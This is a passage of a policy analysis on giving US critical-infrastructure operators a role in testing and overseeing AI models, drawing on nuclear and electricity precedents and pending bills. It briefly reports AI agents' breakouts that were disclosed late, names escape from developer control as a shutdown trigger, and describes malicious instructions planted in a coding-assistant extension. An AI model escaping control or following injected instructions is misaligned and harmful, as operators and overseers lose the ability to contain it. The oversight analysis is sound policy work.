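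Large operators have their own organisation, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its biggest goal is to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026). Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that it has nearly 50 leading companies in six sectors as members, with chief executives from six more joining in November. The alliance exchanges information with the sectors' information-sharing centres and has published advice for executives on AI-driven threats, but it has no public role in testing models.

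The government continues to favour cooperation. On December 2 it said it was bringing AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and operators together to harden their systems, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The government's immediate advice was to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break, a step that does not involve operators in judging AI models.

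Operators cannot prepare for dangers that developers have not told them about, and developers' record is the best argument against relying on voluntary disclosure alone. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

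### AI as a seventeenth sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the President to designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector alongside the existing 16. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector to include developers, data centres, AI chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

The group's main argument is that many industries depend on a few companies' models, so a single compromise could spread widely. It gives the example of an attacker who inserted malicious instructions into the extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant in July 2025. The extension had 964,000 installations, and the code failed to run only because of a syntax error. The weakness was in the extension, not in a foundation model, but the case shows how many users a fault in a supplier's AI product can reach.

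Designation would give the sector a lead agency, a place in the government's national risk plan, and intelligence assessments that officials could share with companies. AI companies would have to report incidents under CIRCIA. ARI also wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit data centres and work with AI companies to develop enforceable security standards. Most new duties would therefore fall on AI companies. Operators would gain a regular forum for planning with them, but no right to test their models.

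The reporting duty may add less than it appears to, because CISA's proposed rule probably already covers the main developers. Designation would also not close the rule's gap for harm that a developer's agent causes in someone else's network.

There is also a precedent against creating a new sector for AI. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to make space systems a sector, partly because they were already part of so many others, as AI is. ARI replies that space already had regulators, that no authority covers AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that threats such as stolen model weights have no parallel elsewhere. This is a good argument for making some agency responsible for AI, but the agency could do that work within the information technology sector, which CISA already looks after. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), former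 Homeland Security official Matt Hayden says he expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, through either a new sector or an existing one.

### Resilience in the operators' own use of AI

The other proposals mostly concern the model or its developer. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on December 3, starts with what happens when operators depend on AI. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to control.

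They point out that AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs electricity, water and telecoms. A utility might need a model to help restore power after a blackout that had also shut down the data centre running the model. They also expect AI to replace some workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They address their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other bodies, and want action before AI becomes too costly to change or remove.

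Keeping staff who can run a plant without AI costs an operator money. Suppose AI could replace six control-room staff who cost $120,000 a year each. The company would save $720,000 a year by replacing all six, but only $360,000 if it kept three to run the plant by hand in an emergency. Managers see the extra cost every year but the benefit perhaps once in a decade. Some will cut the backup unless a regulator inspects it and, where the regulator sets prices, lets the utility recover the cost from customers.

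Industry groups also press for this approach. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from operators, government and the security community, and argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy. In Britain, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the technology trade association techUK, recommends using the purchase of an AI system as a checkpoint, because most operators buy AI instead of building it. This would give operators some control over models without a new law. An operator can refuse to buy a model whose supplier shows no evidence of testing, though a small operator may have no better supplier.

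### Compulsory review before release

The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make the government's voluntary early access to models a condition of release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models and tell it how they had trained and safety-tested them. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

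The NSA would check whether models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Like the scheme under the June order, the review would not cover bad advice to plant staff. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, also wants CISA to have enough staff and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids. Under his plans, operators would thus receive help but would not review models.

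The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, relies more on outside assessors. Developers would have to publish information about their most capable models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Companies that only use AI built by others, as most operators do, would have the lightest duties. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would license the assessors and could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

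Other proposals would let the government stop a model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

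Anthropic has pitched a narrower bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this limit after the June export order, but operators that depend on a model would also benefit from a court hearing before they lost it.

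According to published accounts of these bills, operators have no role as reviewers and no right to test a model or see the results. This is a particular weakness in the Kill Switch Act, because an order to shut down a dangerous model could also disable a hospital system that relied on it. The department would need to know beforehand which services use the model and how long they could operate without it.

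A short test by operators could fit into a compulsory review. Five engineers could mark 200 fault scenarios in a 40-hour week, at an average of one hour per scenario. They would have to write the scenarios beforehand, and the law would have to give them access to the model or its answers. Congress does not appear to have passed any of the bills by early December, and sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills after a new Congress meets in January.

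### Which agency leads

Under the June order, the Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, the NSA decides which models count as covered, and CISA helps small operators. ARI would make CISA the lead agency for AI, while the two bills on reviewing models rely mainly on the Commerce Department and the NSA. Hayden told Johnson that any attempt to name one lead agency would start a turf war.

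Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the ARI report, argues for CISA because it already coordinates across departments and works with eight sectors. It knows operators better than the NSA does and has experience with a wider range of industries than the Treasury. But CISA has lost staff and funding, and it cannot run the NSA's classified tests. A sensible division would leave those tests with the NSA and make CISA the single point of contact for operators outside finance, so that a water company would not have to learn which department handles each kind of AI problem.

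The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force meant to coordinate the government's dealings with operators and AI companies, has made CISA's position less certain. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, with vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the Department of Homeland Security among the agencies the task force will work with, so CISA may still contribute through its parent department.

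The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including those to critical infrastructure. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael of the Defense Department is to build a system through which developers can warn the government about hacks and other incidents.

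CNA reported that on November 12 the task force's members discussed national standards for those developers' reports and ways to encourage operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Protection from lawsuits would make operators more willing to report, but it would not give them a role in testing models. By early December the task force did not appear to have published a proposal on either subject. If its 120-day deadline runs from October 15, its own report is due on February 12, 2027.

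### How nuclear plants inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches the crew at work, examines equipment and records, and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare.

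Confidentiality encourages candour, and so does the inspectors' experience, because people who run a similar reactor are hard to mislead. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court supported this confidentiality by letting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. It relies on pressure from other chief executives and on the industry's insurer, which considers INPO's assessments. The regulator handles enforcement. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the necessary changes had not been made. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

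Industry and federal oversight together can still miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The company, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and federal inspectors had all missed the corrosion for years.

### How the electricity industry writes binding rules

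The electricity industry followed voluntary reliability standards until a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. NERC's committees of industry experts draft a standard, companies and other interested groups vote on it, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but does not write the standard itself.

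This process brings in engineers' knowledge of which precautions are practical, and a company that reports its own breach can expect a smaller penalty. Companies are less candid than they are with INPO, because an admission can still lead to a fine, but enforcement is much stronger. Companies can also weaken a rule that would cost them money, although FERC can reject the weakened rule.

The larger problem for AI is that standards take years to put in place, while new models can appear within months. FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on suppliers' security in July 2016 and approved it in October 2018. It took effect in October 2020, more than four years after the order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. A standard for AI would therefore have to avoid naming specific models or setting fixed test scores. It could instead require companies to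 test each new version, record which one is running and keep a way to work without it.

### Why AI models are harder to oversee this way

INPO's teams and NERC's auditors examine plants that power companies run. A similar team could check how a utility uses Claude, whether staff can override it and what happens when it fails. The team could not see how Anthropic trained the model, and neither INPO nor FERC has authority over Anthropic.

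Nuclear companies also have an unusual reason to correct each other. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, whereas a bank has much less to lose if a distant waterworks uses AI badly. The United States has fewer than 60 nuclear power plants, but CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Mutual inspection among that many organisations is impossible, though the largest operators in a few sectors could manage it.

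NUPIC, a less famous nuclear arrangement, is closer to the problem of AI. Through this group, nuclear companies jointly audit the makers of safety equipment, so many buyers can rely on one team's report. Federal rules hold the companies responsible for the quality of this equipment, and a supplier that refused an audit would lose business. Banks and utilities could form a similar team to examine how a developer tests and updates its models. A large developer might refuse, because infrastructure may provide only a small share of its revenue. It would have more reason to agree if regulators barred operators from using unaudited models for their most dangerous tasks.

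### Customers as judges

Operators are the developers' customers, so they have reason both to find faults in a model and to keep quiet about them. A bank that relies on a model for its fraud checks may not want the public to know how often the model fails. A trusted partner may soften its criticism because the developer can exclude that partner from the next early release.

Operators can have conflicts of interest beyond the AI they buy. A utility might spend $2 million a year on a developer's models and sell $100 million of electricity to the same developer's data centre. A declaration covering only AI contracts would omit the larger interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in an even more awkward position, because they belong to a critical-infrastructure sector and also develop their own models.

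Independent assessors, the usual alternative, also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator might still hope for another contract. Operators at least suffer the losses when a faulty model fails in their plants. It would be best for operators to supply evidence and a public authority to make the decision. Operators should declare all their financial ties to the developer and report every test, including the ones that went well. Developers should not be able to withdraw access because an operator reported a fault.

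### Competition for places

If early access became permanent, sectors would compete for it. For example, if a developer offered 50 places and officials divided them equally among 16 sectors, each sector would get three, with two left over. Three water companies could hardly represent the tens of thousands of water systems in the United States.

Officials choosing who gets access to a model could protect more operators by giving most places to the makers of software and equipment that many sectors share, and the rest to operators that can test those products in real plants. Everyone with access should have to help warn those without it. Electricity companies could argue for priority because almost every other service stops without power, and banks because they have the staff to use the model at once, but both arguments favour large companies. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which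 now spans 12 sectors, could advise on the choice, but officials should decide by published criteria because the alliance's members would also be candidates.

### Duplicated rules

Operators can fairly object that they already answer to several authorities. An electricity company that had to send the same AI test results to CISA, the Energy Department, NERC and a state regulator would have more paperwork and less time for repairs. techUK recommends adding AI to existing incident-reporting systems and reusing evidence from one assessment in others.

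Shared tests would save even more time. If 100 utilities each spent 200 hours testing the same model, the total would be 20,000 hours. One joint test of 200 hours, followed by a 20-hour check at each utility, would take 2,200. But any mistake in the joint test would affect all 100 utilities, so the local checks should concentrate on the equipment and procedures that the joint test left out.
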